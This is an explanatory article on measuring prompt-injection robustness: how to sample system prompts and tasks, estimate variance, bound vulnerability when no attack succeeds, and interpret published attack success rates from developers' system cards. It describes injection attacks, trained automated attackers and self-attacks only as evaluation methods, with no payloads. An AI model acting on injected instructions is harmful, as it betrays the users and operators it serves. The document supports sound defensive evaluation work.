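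Model-written prompts can be realistic. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, people had drafted the prompt with a language model's help for 45% of the agents. But prompts that all come from one source can be too similar. A model given 50 different job descriptions, tool lists and company policies will write a more varied set than a model asked for 50 versions of one prompt, although the style may still be similar throughout.

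Paraphrases do help measure *ω* itself, for instance when an operator wants to know whether small edits to its prompt are safe. Real revisions are usually a better test, and an operator can use its own past and planned versions. Anthropic's published prompts for its Sonnet models changed by an average of 1,319 words between releases, counting additions and deletions, which is much more than a swap of synonyms.

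### What if the people choosing the prompts favour one result?

Statistical models that treat prompts as a random factor assume that the tested prompts resemble a random draw. Researchers who write or pick their own materials don't choose them at random, and their expectations can affect the choice even if they don't intend to cheat.

Strickland and Suben (2012), in *Experimenter Philosophy*, tested this directly. They asked Yale undergraduates to act as experimenters and gave each student one of two opposing hypotheses about how people think about consciousness. The students wrote sentences for an experiment on their hypothesis, and other people's ratings of those sentences tended to favour the hypothesis the writers had received. The students never met the raters, so the bias must have come through the materials.

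One commentary on Yarkoni's article argues that if researchers choose materials in a systematic way, adding a random effect to the analysis doesn't correct the error, because the whole sample is biased in one direction. The estimated spread may even be small, since a person with one idea of a typical prompt will write similar prompts. The commentary proposes having teams with opposing expectations produce the materials.

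A company that sells a defence and writes its own test prompts is in much the same position as the students. Its engineers had a certain kind of application in mind, and their test prompts will probably resemble it. A researcher who hopes to break the defence may start with long documents and permissive assistants.

Adversarial teams, in which a defence's developer and a sceptic both choose test contexts, are practical for injection tests. The two sides agree on the target population, and each nominates the same number of contexts before seeing any results. Evaluators then test every defence in all of them. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in the developer's contexts and 15% in the sceptic's. Evaluators should keep the two figures separate, because neither side chose at random and the 8.5% average therefore doesn't estimate anything about real deployments. If both figures were around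 2%, it would be hard to attribute the result to a favourable choice of prompts.

Evaluators have less discretion when they draw prompts at random from a list that somebody else compiled. Cui and colleagues chose their 30 chatbot prompts this way. They still chose the list, and an evaluator can still favor one result through the choice of filters and strata, but readers can see those choices and try others.

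### Are five to ten well-chosen contexts enough?

Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis disagree with sampling materials in order to generalize to materials that weren't sampled. In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), they argue that psychologists usually choose materials unsystematically, in ways nobody can reproduce, and then average over them, so faulty materials get in easily and stay hidden. They propose drawing materials from strata with a procedure called Mix-and-Match and examining the results in a graph called a stimulus plot.

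*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) argues that the purpose of using several stimuli is to make sure an effect occurs for the reason the researcher believes. On this view, five to ten carefully chosen stimuli can be more than enough in many situations, and the consistency of the results matters more than their average.

A stimulus plot shows the result for each stimulus, sorted by size, next to the spread that chance alone would produce if all the true effects were equal. Simonsohn applies it to an experiment on whether people find it more acceptable to reveal somebody's secret wrongdoing when the wrongdoing was intentional. Across 20 stories, acceptability ratings averaged 3.20 for intentional acts and 2.55 for unintentional ones. In the plot, nearly half of the stories showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping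 vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to reveal the deliberate case to get him help, which would be a different reason from the one in the hypothesis.

In another experiment, the average effect was close to zero, but there were large individual effects in both directions. Participants chose Black partners for a task 22% of the time when the photograph showed an expansive pose and 23% of the time when it showed a constricted one. The original paper concluded that pose made no difference for Black partners. But participants chose one of these men 13% of the time in the expansive pose and 47% in the constricted one, and about half of the differences for individual men were statistically significant.

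An injection test can use the same graph. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 attacks in each of eight contexts, and the numbers of successes are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 15. The overall rate is 6%, which doesn't show that one context accounts for 15 of the 24 successes. If every context had a true rate of 6%, the highest of the eight would typically be 5 or 6 successes, so 15 is far more than chance would produce. The evaluator can then read the transcripts from that context to look for the cause. Its system prompt may tell the agent to act on requests in incoming email, or the success check may be faulty.

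A small, carefully chosen set of contexts suits tests of why a defence works. If a defence marks untrusted text so that the model will treat it as data, eight contexts that differ in task, document length and tools may be enough to show whether the marking has that effect. A small set also suits finding errors in a new benchmark, or checking whether a defence's apparent advantage over another comes from a single unusual context.

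A hand-picked set of contexts is unsuitable for estimating how often deployments are vulnerable, because it has no known relationship to the population of deployments, whatever its size. Even ten contexts drawn at random would have about a 60% chance of missing a weakness that affects 5% of deployments. Psychologists can often set such rare cases aside as exceptions to a general theory, but these cases may be the main risk for a security team.

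Simonsohn also treats variety as important. In *LinkedOut* (2025), a generally admiring review of an experiment on racial discrimination, Simonsohn criticizes the lack of diversity in the stimuli. Stimulus plots also work with any number of contexts, so an evaluator who draws a larger random sample can still plot each one.

*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that researchers who repeat an experiment should draw new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more of them, so that the result doesn't depend on oddities of the original set. Evaluators of prompt injection robustness have another reason to draw new prompts, because developers can tune their defences to published ones, deliberately or not. Rerunning the old prompts is useful for measuring change over time, but new prompts sampled from the same frame give better evidence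 about deployments that the developers haven't seen.

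## How many contexts are needed, and how should the results be analysed?

The number of contexts an evaluator needs depends on how much the attack success rate varies between contexts, which can't be known before testing some of them. Messing proposes running a small pilot first and using it to estimate how precise larger tests would be. The method comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to study the reliability of tests and ratings.

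### What a pilot can estimate

The pilot runs every task under every system prompt several times, which is called a crossed design. A statistical model then divides the variation in the results into variance components. Attacks may succeed more often under some system prompts, whatever the task, and more often in some tasks, whatever the prompt. A task may also be easy to attack under one prompt and hard under another, which is called an interaction. The rest is variation between repeated runs of the same task under the same prompt.

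Let *A*, *B*, *C* and *E* be the variances for prompts, tasks, their interaction and single runs. If a test has *P* prompts, *T* tasks and *R* repeats of each combination, the variance of its average result is

*A*/*P* + *B*/*T* + *C*/(*PT*) + *E*/(*PTR*),

and the square root of that is the standard error. Messing's full formula also has terms for temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The simplified version extends the earlier two-term formula for templates and trials by treating the tasks as a sample too. Adding tasks or repeats does nothing to *A*/*P*, and adding prompts or repeats does nothing to *B*/*T*.

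Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 test items, three wordings of the prompt and five repeats, or 450 runs, to get usable estimates. He tested this by predicting the variance of a larger experiment on rating political texts from a subset of that size. The prediction was within 6% for one scoring method and 25.5% too low for another, but the ranking of the sources of variance was correct both times. A separate pilot would probably do a little worse, because the subset shared data with the full experiment.

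He also simulated an analysis that ignores the choice of prompt, judge and temperature. With 20 test items, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true value 42% of the time. With 2,000 items, it did so 7% of the time, because the interval was narrower but the estimate was still off by the same amount. He chose the variances in this simulation for illustration.

### Judges mattered more than wording

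Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which language models judge whether an answer is safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Interactions of the judge with the test item and with the prompt added 16.7% and 12.4%, while prompt wording alone contributed under 0.5%. The April 2026 version of the paper divides the judges' share differently, with 43.9% coming from disagreement about particular items, but the judges still mattered far more than the wording.

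On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all the terms involving the prompt together accounted for 2.7% of the variance. The share rose to 6.1% when the analysis used log-odds, and to 70% when a fifth wording, which Messing had excluded, was included with all its answers scored as wrong. The decision to exclude that wording therefore affected the result much more than the differences among the other four did. An evaluator who drops a system prompt because the agent malfunctions under it is making a similar decision.

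These results don't justify testing injection defences with a single system prompt. A language model wrote the alternative wordings as paraphrases, and Messing calls the resulting estimates a lower bound. Neither benchmark involved an attacker or compared prompts from different applications. The finding about judges does apply to injection tests that use a model to decide whether an attack succeeded, as Cui and colleagues did. AgentDojo avoids this source of variance because it checks outcomes with ordinary code.

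The percentages also depend on the scale. About 94% of the answers in the safety benchmark were safe. In the April version, switching to log-odds raised the share for disagreement about particular items from 44% to 87%. Messing's simulations did not cover rates below 10% or above 90%. A good defence against prompt injection should have an attack success rate below 10%, so the simulations don't show how well the method works in the range where evaluators would most like to use it.

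A low success rate also makes the pilot less informative. If attacks succeed 3% of the time, 450 runs produce about 13 successes, which is very few for estimating how much of the variation comes from prompts, tasks and their interaction. An evaluator could get more successes by using a stronger attack in the pilot, but would then have to assume that success varies in the same way for weaker attacks.

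### Two ways to spend 3,000 runs

Suppose a pilot gives an average attack success rate of 3% and variances, in squared percentage points, of 9 for system prompts, 16 for tasks, 4 for their interaction and 262 for single runs. These variances add up to 291, which is the variance of any yes-or-no outcome that occurs 3% of the time (3 × 97).

One evaluator uses three prompts, 20 tasks and 50 repeats, or 3,000 runs in total. The variance of the average is 9/3 + 16/20 + 4/60 + 262/3,000, or about 3.95, so the standard error is about 2.0 points. About three quarters of the variance comes from using only three prompts.

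Another evaluator uses 30 prompts and 100 tasks and runs each combination once, also for a total of 3,000 runs. The variance is 0.30 + 0.16 + 0.001 + 0.09 = 0.55, and the standard error is about 0.74 points. The first evaluator would need about 50 prompts to halve their standard error while keeping 20 tasks and 50 repeats. The table shows some designs in between.

| System prompts | Tasks | Repeats | Standard error (points) |
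|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 20 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 100 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 75 | 1 | 0.73 |

The ordinary formula for a proportion gives a standard error of 0.31 points for every row. For the design with three prompts and 20 tasks, the true standard error is more than six times as large.

Although single runs account for 262 of the 291 units of variance, the budget is better spent on new combinations of prompt and task than on repeats. Every additional run reduces the single-run part of the error, but a new combination also reduces the other parts. With one run per combination, the best split makes *A*/*P* equal to *B*/*T*, which here means about 41 prompts and 73 tasks. Small departures from this split barely increase the error.

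Finding and checking a system prompt usually takes more work than running an attack again. This can justify stopping at ten prompts, which already lowers the standard error from 1.8 to 1.1 points with the same 100 tasks, but it rarely justifies stopping at three.

The pilot still needs repeated runs of each combination, because with a single run an analyst can't tell an interaction from run-to-run noise. Judd and colleagues describe the same problem in psychology experiments that observe each person once per condition, where the analysis has to combine the two variances. Once the pilot has estimated the two variances separately, the main test doesn't need repeats.

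Crossing also requires every task to make sense under every prompt. This works for thirty versions of an office assistant, but a refund agent can't do a coding agent's tasks. If the evaluator samples whole deployments, as recommended above for realism, each context comes with its own tasks. The variance of the average is then the variance between contexts divided by the number of contexts, plus the variance between tasks in the same context divided by the total number of tasks, plus the run noise. The evaluator can still estimate the average rate and its error, but can't tell whether a context is vulnerable because of its prompt or its tasks.

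Adding tasks can do little to make a benchmark more reliable, as tests of agents' abilities show. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 30,000 runs from nine agent benchmarks, each of which used only two or three scaffolds, the software that runs the agent. It measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences. For fixed combinations of model and scaffold, reliability was at least 0.935 on every benchmark. For models averaged over scaffolds, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. The lowest value came from Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks and two scaffolds, and an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised it only to 0.153. These benchmarks tested whether agents complete their work, so the figures don't carry over to attacks, but the same calculation applies to attack tests.

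### When every context comes out clean

Evaluators of a strong defence may find no vulnerable contexts. The standard error is then zero, which is not useful, but they can still calculate an exact upper confidence limit on the proportion of contexts that are vulnerable.

Suppose a share *v* of the target population is vulnerable. The chance that *k* randomly drawn contexts are all sound is (1 − *v*)^*k*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *v* at which that chance falls to 5%:

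*v* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*).

For three contexts the bound is 63%, so most deployments in the population could be vulnerable even if the test finds no vulnerability in any of the three. The next table gives the bound for other numbers of contexts, including when the test finds only half of the vulnerable contexts it examines.

| Contexts tested, none found vulnerable | Upper bound if the test finds every vulnerable context | Upper bound if it finds half |
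|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 59 | 5% | 10% |
| 299 | 1% | 2% |

For larger samples the bound is close to 3/*k*. The number of attacks run in each context matters only because it affects the chance of detecting a weakness. If one context out of 59 is vulnerable, the bound rises from 5% to 7.8%. Keeping it at 5% would take 93 contexts with only one vulnerable.

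The standard bound is valid only if testing detects every vulnerable context. The evaluator has to define "vulnerable", for example as an attack success rate of at least 5%. Twenty independent runs in a context with a rate of exactly 5% produce at least one success 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). If testing detects a share *d* of vulnerable contexts, the bound for *k* clean contexts becomes (1 − 0.05^(1/*k*))/*d*. With 59 clean contexts and 20 runs in each, the bound is therefore 7.7% instead of 5%. With 59 runs in each, the chance of detection is 95% and the bound is 5.2%. Detecting a 1% success rate with the same confidence requires 299 runs per context.

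Those calculations also assume that the tested attack is the one that matters, so the bound applies only to weaknesses that the chosen attacker could find within the chosen number of tries. When Kurakin and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon attack itself, only 38% of the scenarios it broke within 320 tries were broken in the first 150, and nobody knows how many more it would have broken within 1,000.

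This is another reason to give every context the same number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses a jailbreak experiment that sampled eight responses under each of 49 system configurations, so every harmful request had 392 chances. Results from a context that gets 392 tries aren't comparable with results from one that gets ten.

### A model for rare successes

The variance formula gives the right standard error for the average, but it can't describe individual system prompts. In the 3,000-run example, a prompt two standard deviations below the mean would have a rate of −3%.

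A logistic mixed model avoids impossible rates by working with log-odds. Each run has a probability of success *p*, and the model is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β* + *u* + *v* + *w*,

where *β* is the log-odds in a typical case, *u* depends on the system prompt, *v* on the task, and *w* on the combination of the two. The model treats *u*, *v* and *w* as random draws from bell curves centred on zero, and the software estimates the width of each curve. Statisticians call the effects of prompts and tasks crossed because the same tasks recur under different prompts. No separate term for run noise is necessary, since a run with a given *p* is simply a biased coin toss.

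On this scale, each effect multiplies the odds of success. A prompt that doubles the odds raises a 1% success rate to 2% and a 20% success rate to 33%. This is more plausible than adding the same number of percentage points to both.

Converting the results back to percentages requires some care. Suppose the typical system prompt has a rate of 1% and the standard deviation of *u* is 1.5, leaving the tasks aside. The average rate over all prompts is about 2.6%, because the few prompts with high rates raise the average far more than those with low rates lower it. One prompt in 20 has a rate above about 10.6%. Statistical software usually prints only *β*, which here corresponds to 1%, and an evaluator who published that as the average attack success rate would understate it by more than half.

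To compare two defences, the analyst adds a term for the defence and, following Barr and colleagues, lets its effect vary by prompt and by task.

Sakib and colleagues tested for this kind of variation between models, using their data on where the attacker's text appears. They fitted an ordinary logistic regression with model, location, environment and the attacker's task as fixed effects. Letting the effect of location differ between models improved the fit by 1,351.5, on a scale where chance would give about 26. Location on its own explained almost nothing, because it made some models more vulnerable and others less so.

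Some researchers who study attacks already use mixed models. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted one to attempts at jailbreaking four models. On the log-odds scale, the variance was 3.67 for the prompts and 0.43 for the study's participants. A prompt one standard deviation (1.92) stronger than the typical prompt would therefore have almost seven times the odds of success. If the typical prompt succeeded 3% of the time, the stronger one would succeed about 17% of the time. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) analysed 20,812 attack outcomes with random effects for the area of risk, the attack template and the target model.

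The prompts in both studies came from the attacker's side. Neither study's statistical model included a random effect for the target's system prompt, so the conclusions extend to new attacks much better than to new deployments. The same software could estimate that effect if the data were available.

A mixed model can also support the claim that some feature of the context *doesn't* matter, but a non-significant result isn't enough for that. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) studied attackers who publish material on subjects that few other pages cover, hoping a model will find and use it. The analysis included a random effect for each subject and tested whether the tone of the user's prompt, among other things, could change the odds of success by a given factor. The data ruled out a doubling, but the paper concludes that smaller effects remain possible. Doubling the odds for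 an attack that usually succeeds 3% of the time would raise its success rate to 5.8%, so security teams might want a tighter limit.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended statistical models of this kind in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often present as one. Benchmark accuracy is an AI model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions the benchmark could have included, of which the actual ones are a sample.

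Benchmark accuracy treats the questions as a fixed factor, while generalized accuracy treats them as a random one. The two estimates may therefore be nearly the same but differ in their uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Researchers usually calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. Keller and colleagues report that this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. They compared it with mixed models on simulated data and on results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but they require more assumptions about how difficulty varies between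 questions.

They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Several models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the tables, the models were more consistent when given the same question repeatedly, but the questions differed more in difficulty. Similarly, if two agents had the same attack success rate, one might fail every time in a few tasks and the other occasionally in all of them. A developer could fix the first by changing those tasks, but would need a better defence for the second.

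In an injection test, the corresponding quantities would be the attack success rate in the contexts tested and the rate in the population those contexts came from. NIST's version treats the question as the random factor, so if all the questions use one template, generalized accuracy describes only new questions in that template. To cover other templates, the evaluator has to sample several and give them their own random effect.

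### Where the models break down

A mixed model fitted to three system prompts will give an estimate of the variance across prompts, but that estimate is close to worthless. If rates follow a bell curve across prompts and the estimated standard deviation is 3 points, the 95% range for the true value is 1.6 to 19 points with three prompts, 1.8 to 8.6 with five, and 2.4 to 4.0 with 30. These ranges leave out the noise from single runs, which would widen them.

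Messing advises using at least three wordings. In his simulations with three or more, the estimated variance for prompts was on average within 4% of the true value, but single estimates can be far too high or too low. Intervals based on so few wordings also contain the true value 80% to 90% of the time instead of 95%. The parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model many times, corrects this but takes more computation. The software also often estimates a variance of exactly zero, which an analyst may misread as evidence that prompts don't matter.

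Hardy and colleagues, who used two or three scaffolds per benchmark, had the same problem. They estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models, again on a scale from 0 to 1. On Online-Mind2Web the estimate was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577, which includes both near-total disagreement and fairly good agreement.

Cells with no successful attacks cause a different problem. The log-odds of a zero success rate is minus infinity, so a regression that gives each context its own fixed effect has no finite estimate for a context where every attack failed. Researchers often avoid this by adding a small number to the counts. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested 20 scenarios with the attacker's text arriving at one of the first five steps of the agent's work. No attack succeeded at the fourth or fifth step, and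 the paper reports log-odds of −3.05 for both, a value it identifies as a floor set by the correction.

That value corresponds to a success rate of 4.5%, which is about what you get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the 20 real failures. Adding half of each would give 2.4%. From the real data, we can conclude only that the rate is probably below 14%. Attacks also failed at every step in five of the 20 scenarios, and a model with an effect for each scenario would need a correction for those too.

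In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) handled this problem with penalized regression, which pulls extreme estimates towards moderate values. The study tested direct injection against customer-service agents in ten industries, and some combinations of industry and model had rates near 0% or 100%. Random effects similarly pull each context's estimate towards the average of the others. This helps most when some contexts have successful attacks and others have none. If no attack succeeds in any context, the data contain no information about that average, and the zero-failure bound is a better summary than any regression.

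The assumption that the random effects follow a bell curve may also be wrong. The imaginary system B has a rate of 40% in five deployments out of 100 and zero in the rest, and no bell curve has that shape, even in log-odds. A fitted model would spread the risk smoothly, making many deployments look slightly vulnerable and few look as vulnerable as the worst ones are.

An analyst can check for this by simulating new results from the fitted model and comparing them with the real ones. Two useful measures are the number of contexts without a success and the highest success rate in any context, and a stimulus plot shows both. If the real data have many more contexts without a success and a much higher maximum rate than the simulations, it is better to report the share of vulnerable contexts and the success rate among them than to fit one curve to all the contexts.

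### Bayesian models, resampling and leaving one out

A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a range of plausible values for each unknown, and updates it with the data. The prior helps keep the estimated variance between prompts plausible when there are few prompts. The model also gives finite estimates for clean contexts and a direct prediction for a new context. Hardy and colleagues chose a Bayesian model partly because variance estimates become unstable when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. They also analysed the nine benchmarks together, so that scaffolds and models shared between benchmarks added to the evidence about each variance.

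With three contexts, however, the result depends mostly on the prior. An evaluator can show how much by repeating the analysis with two or three reasonable priors, such as one in which system prompts typically change the odds by a factor of 1.5 and another in which they typically change them by a factor of five. If the upper limit for a new context moves from 8% to 40%, the test had too few contexts to settle the question, and the evaluator should report both limits.

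Resampling needs fewer assumptions. The evaluator draws contexts at random from the tested set, allowing repeats and keeping all the runs for each context, until the new set is as large as the original. The evaluator then calculates the average, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Drawing individual runs instead would ignore which runs share a context and reproduce the narrow interval of the pooled analysis.

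The unit of resampling determines what the interval covers. Zhang resampled whole pairs of scenario and attack message, keeping together the results for every model and judge, which accounts for the tendency of an effective message to work on several models. But the 100 messages came from only ten industries, so the interval describes new messages in those industries. To cover other industries, the analysis would have to resample industries. An analysis of a design that crosses prompts with tasks would have to resample both.

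Resampling only reuses results from the contexts that were tested. For the earlier example of three templates with rates of 1%, 2% and 6%, it gives a 95% interval from 1% to 6%, which is just the range of the three results, whereas Student's *t* gave an upper limit of 9.6%. If all three rates are zero, the interval is zero to zero. Resampling becomes reasonable with a few dozen contexts, though it will still miss rare weaknesses that didn't appear in the sample.

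Evaluators can also leave out one application at a time, with all its prompts and tasks, and repeat the analysis on the rest. In the example of eight contexts with 50 attacks each, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 15 attacks succeeded, for an overall rate of 6%. The rate falls to 2.6% if the last context is left out and rises to 6.9% if one of the contexts with no successes is left out instead. Hardy and colleagues did the same with their benchmarks and found that removing CORE-Bench Hard increased the uncertainty most.

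The range from 2.6% to 6.9% shows how much the result depends on a single application. It isn't a confidence interval, because the eight analyses share most of their data. A more demanding test uses the remaining applications to predict the one left out. When the application with 15 successes is left out, the other seven differ from one another no more than chance would produce, so an analyst who had seen only those would have expected at most about four successes in the eighth.

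## What can a reader conclude from a published robustness figure?

Developers publish many of their robustness figures in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that accompany its release. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives results from five prompt injection tests, with attack success rates against the model ranging from 0.07% to 56.87%.

### Five tests of one model

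| Test | Scenarios | Where the attacks came from | Tries per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 37 | Competitions that targeted other models | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success | – |
| Coding, Shade attacker | 40 | Trained on these scenarios against earlier Claude models | 200 | 9.26% of tries, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of tries, 18 scenarios |
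| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 40 | Trained for longer on the same scenarios | 200 | 56.87% of tries, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of tries, 36 scenarios |
| Computer use, Shade attacker | 14 | Optimized on these scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of tries, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of tries, 2 scenarios |
| Browser use | 110 | Developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% of tries, 10 scenarios | 0% |

Gray Swan is the security company that ran the competition Dziemian and colleagues analysed, and Shade is its automated attacker. The safeguards are classifiers that inspect tool results for injected instructions. In the browser test, Anthropic also switched on a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

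Both the type of agent that looks weakest and the ranking of models depend on the test. In the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use and 0.3% in coding, whereas Shade had almost no successes in computer use and a great many in coding. Fable 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 5 in the Gray Swan benchmark (1.0% vs. 4.8%), worse against the original Shade coding attacker (9.26% vs. 2.68%), and better against the stronger one (56.87% vs. 90.93%).

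Anthropic does not state whether the system prompt varied between scenarios in any of the five tests. It ran many of its other safety tests twice, once with no system prompt and once with the prompt from claude.ai, its consumer product. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% with it. In similar conversations about elections, the rates were 90% and 88%. Neither test involved injection, but the results show that a system prompt can affect some kinds of safety much more than others.

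The injection tables also have no margins of error, although several other tables in the card do. Anthropic warns, however, that two successful attacks on Fable 5.1 and five on Opus 5, out of 2,800 attempts on each model, are too few to tell them apart.

### Which model answered?

Some of the figures for Fable 5.1 mostly measure a different model. When a classifier detects certain cybersecurity or biology content, Anthropic's software passes the request to an older Claude model. In the original Shade coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. The stronger attacker also succeeded only against Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of the requests in that case.

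No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in the original test, or in the 2,826 it answered in the stronger one. A reader can't conclude from this that the model is immune, because the classifier decided which requests it answered, and those may have contained weaker attacks.

The 56.87% therefore fairly describes the model and classifiers together under that attack, but not Fable 5.1 alone. A company whose agent rarely works with code may get a different mix of models. In the Gray Swan benchmark, about half of the coding runs went to Opus 4.8, compared with under 10% of the computer use and tool use runs.

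### From 1.0% to a claim about deployment

The 1.0% from the Gray Swan benchmark rests on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, those counts would be compatible with a success rate of 0.02% to 0.16% per try, or about a 0.3% to 2.4% chance of at least one success in 15 tries. A reader can safely conclude that attacks from this collection rarely worked in these 37 scenarios.

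A comparison with other models is also fairly reliable. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

The 1% chance of success in 15 tries is for attacks that nobody had tailored to Fable 5.1, so it doesn't apply to every attacker with 15 tries. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models, and Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions didn't target. The Shade results show how much more an attacker can achieve after training on the scenarios, though Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and risk detection if they try repeatedly.

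The 1.0% figure for Fable 5.1 is a chance of success within the test scenarios, which nobody drew at random from companies' deployments. It therefore doesn't imply that about 99% of companies using the model are safe. Even a company whose agent closely resembled those in the scenarios would need to consider how many attacks it receives. At 0.07% per try, at least one of 1,500 independent attacks would succeed about 65% of the time.

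The benchmark also changes. In July 2026, the news site The Decoder reported success rates after 15 tries of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. In the September card, those rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. In between, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results, and Gray Swan had begun testing with the classifiers that pass requests to older models. In the September results, the rate for Opus 5 was nearly five times the 1.0% rate for the newer Fable 5.1. A reader who used July's 2.0% for Opus 5 instead would find only a twofold difference.

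A result of zero successful attacks is especially easy to overinterpret. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, under a headline suggesting that the model may have solved browser-based injection. Even if those scenarios were a random sample and the test never missed a weakness, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence.

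### Figures for OpenAI and Google models

On October 7, 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The failure rates are therefore about 0.01% and 2.87%, so quoting only the higher score would hide nearly all of the failures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier OpenAI model.

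A reader can't compare a score of 97.13% with Anthropic's results without knowing what it is a percentage of. In the browser test, Fable 5.1 without safeguards resisted 97.36% of attack attempts, but it resisted every attempt in only 91% of scenarios. In the computer use test, it resisted 99.93% of attempts, but it resisted every attempt in only 86% of scenarios. A robustness score could refer to either percentage, and the number of attempts systematically affects only the percentage of scenarios.

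Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI wrote this about alignment tests, but it applies equally well to prompt injection tests.

For Google's Gemini 4, the nearest equivalent is the adaptive test by Kurakin and colleagues, in which the Argon version withstood all 320 attempts in 66% of scenarios. None of the scenarios included a developer's system prompt. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the company PromptArmor, which shares its name with the detector discussed earlier, tests longer business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on another version, Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, Carbon's clean record on the other known benchmarks did not carry over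 to these tasks. However, PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in finding weaknesses that others missed.

### How much evidence does each claim need?

The same test result can support claims of very different breadth. The table sets out four, with the evidence that would justify each.

| What the claim covers | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The tested contexts | "Two of 2,800 tries succeeded in these 14 scenarios" | Correct counts, a reliable success check, a record of the settings |
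| Similar contexts | "The model also resists these attacks in other office assistants" | Several contexts that differ as real assistants do, consistent results, and a reason to expect the same elsewhere |
| A named population of deployments | "At least 95% of the agents on this list withstand 200 tries from this attacker" | A random sample from the list, equal attack effort in each context, and an interval that treats contexts as the sample |
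| One product as configured | "Our refund agent withstood this attacker last week" | Tests of that agent with its own system prompt, tools and safeguards |

In the example about the agents on a list, the tester would need 59 randomly chosen contexts with no breach, provided that the test finds every vulnerable one. There are more browser scenarios than that, 110 in all, but Anthropic curated them and chose environments where the model would always encounter the attack. This is a sensible way to test resistance, but how the scenarios relate to the browser agents that customers run is unknown.

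An operator can test a claim about its own product using that product's prompts, without sampling other companies' prompts. A result for deployments in general can't replace that test. If 95% of deployments resist an attacker, the operator still doesn't know whether its agent is in the other 5%. The general result can help the operator choose a model before the agent exists and decide how much local testing to do.

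Comparisons with older models are easier to support, since both models can face the same attacks in the same contexts. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the Gray Swan benchmark, and the results justify that claim. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date, without limiting the claim to one test. Fable 5.1's changing rank against Opus 5 shows why that limit matters.

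### What should the report disclose?

A reader can match a figure to the right claim only if the evaluator publishes enough about the test. For prompt injection, the essentials are:

- The full text of each context, or a description that covers the agent's purpose, the length of its system prompt, its tools, any few-shot examples, any security instructions, and which actions a person must approve.
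- The target population, the source of the contexts, and every filter or replacement. If the evaluator simply wrote the contexts, the report should make that clear.
- Successes and tries for each context, together with the result when there is no attack.
- The exact model and settings, the safeguards that were on, and how many requests went to another model.
- The attack budget: who or what the attacker was, whether it had trained on these contexts, what feedback it received, and how many tries it had.
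- What any interval covers: more attacks in the same contexts, the average of new contexts, or a single new deployment.

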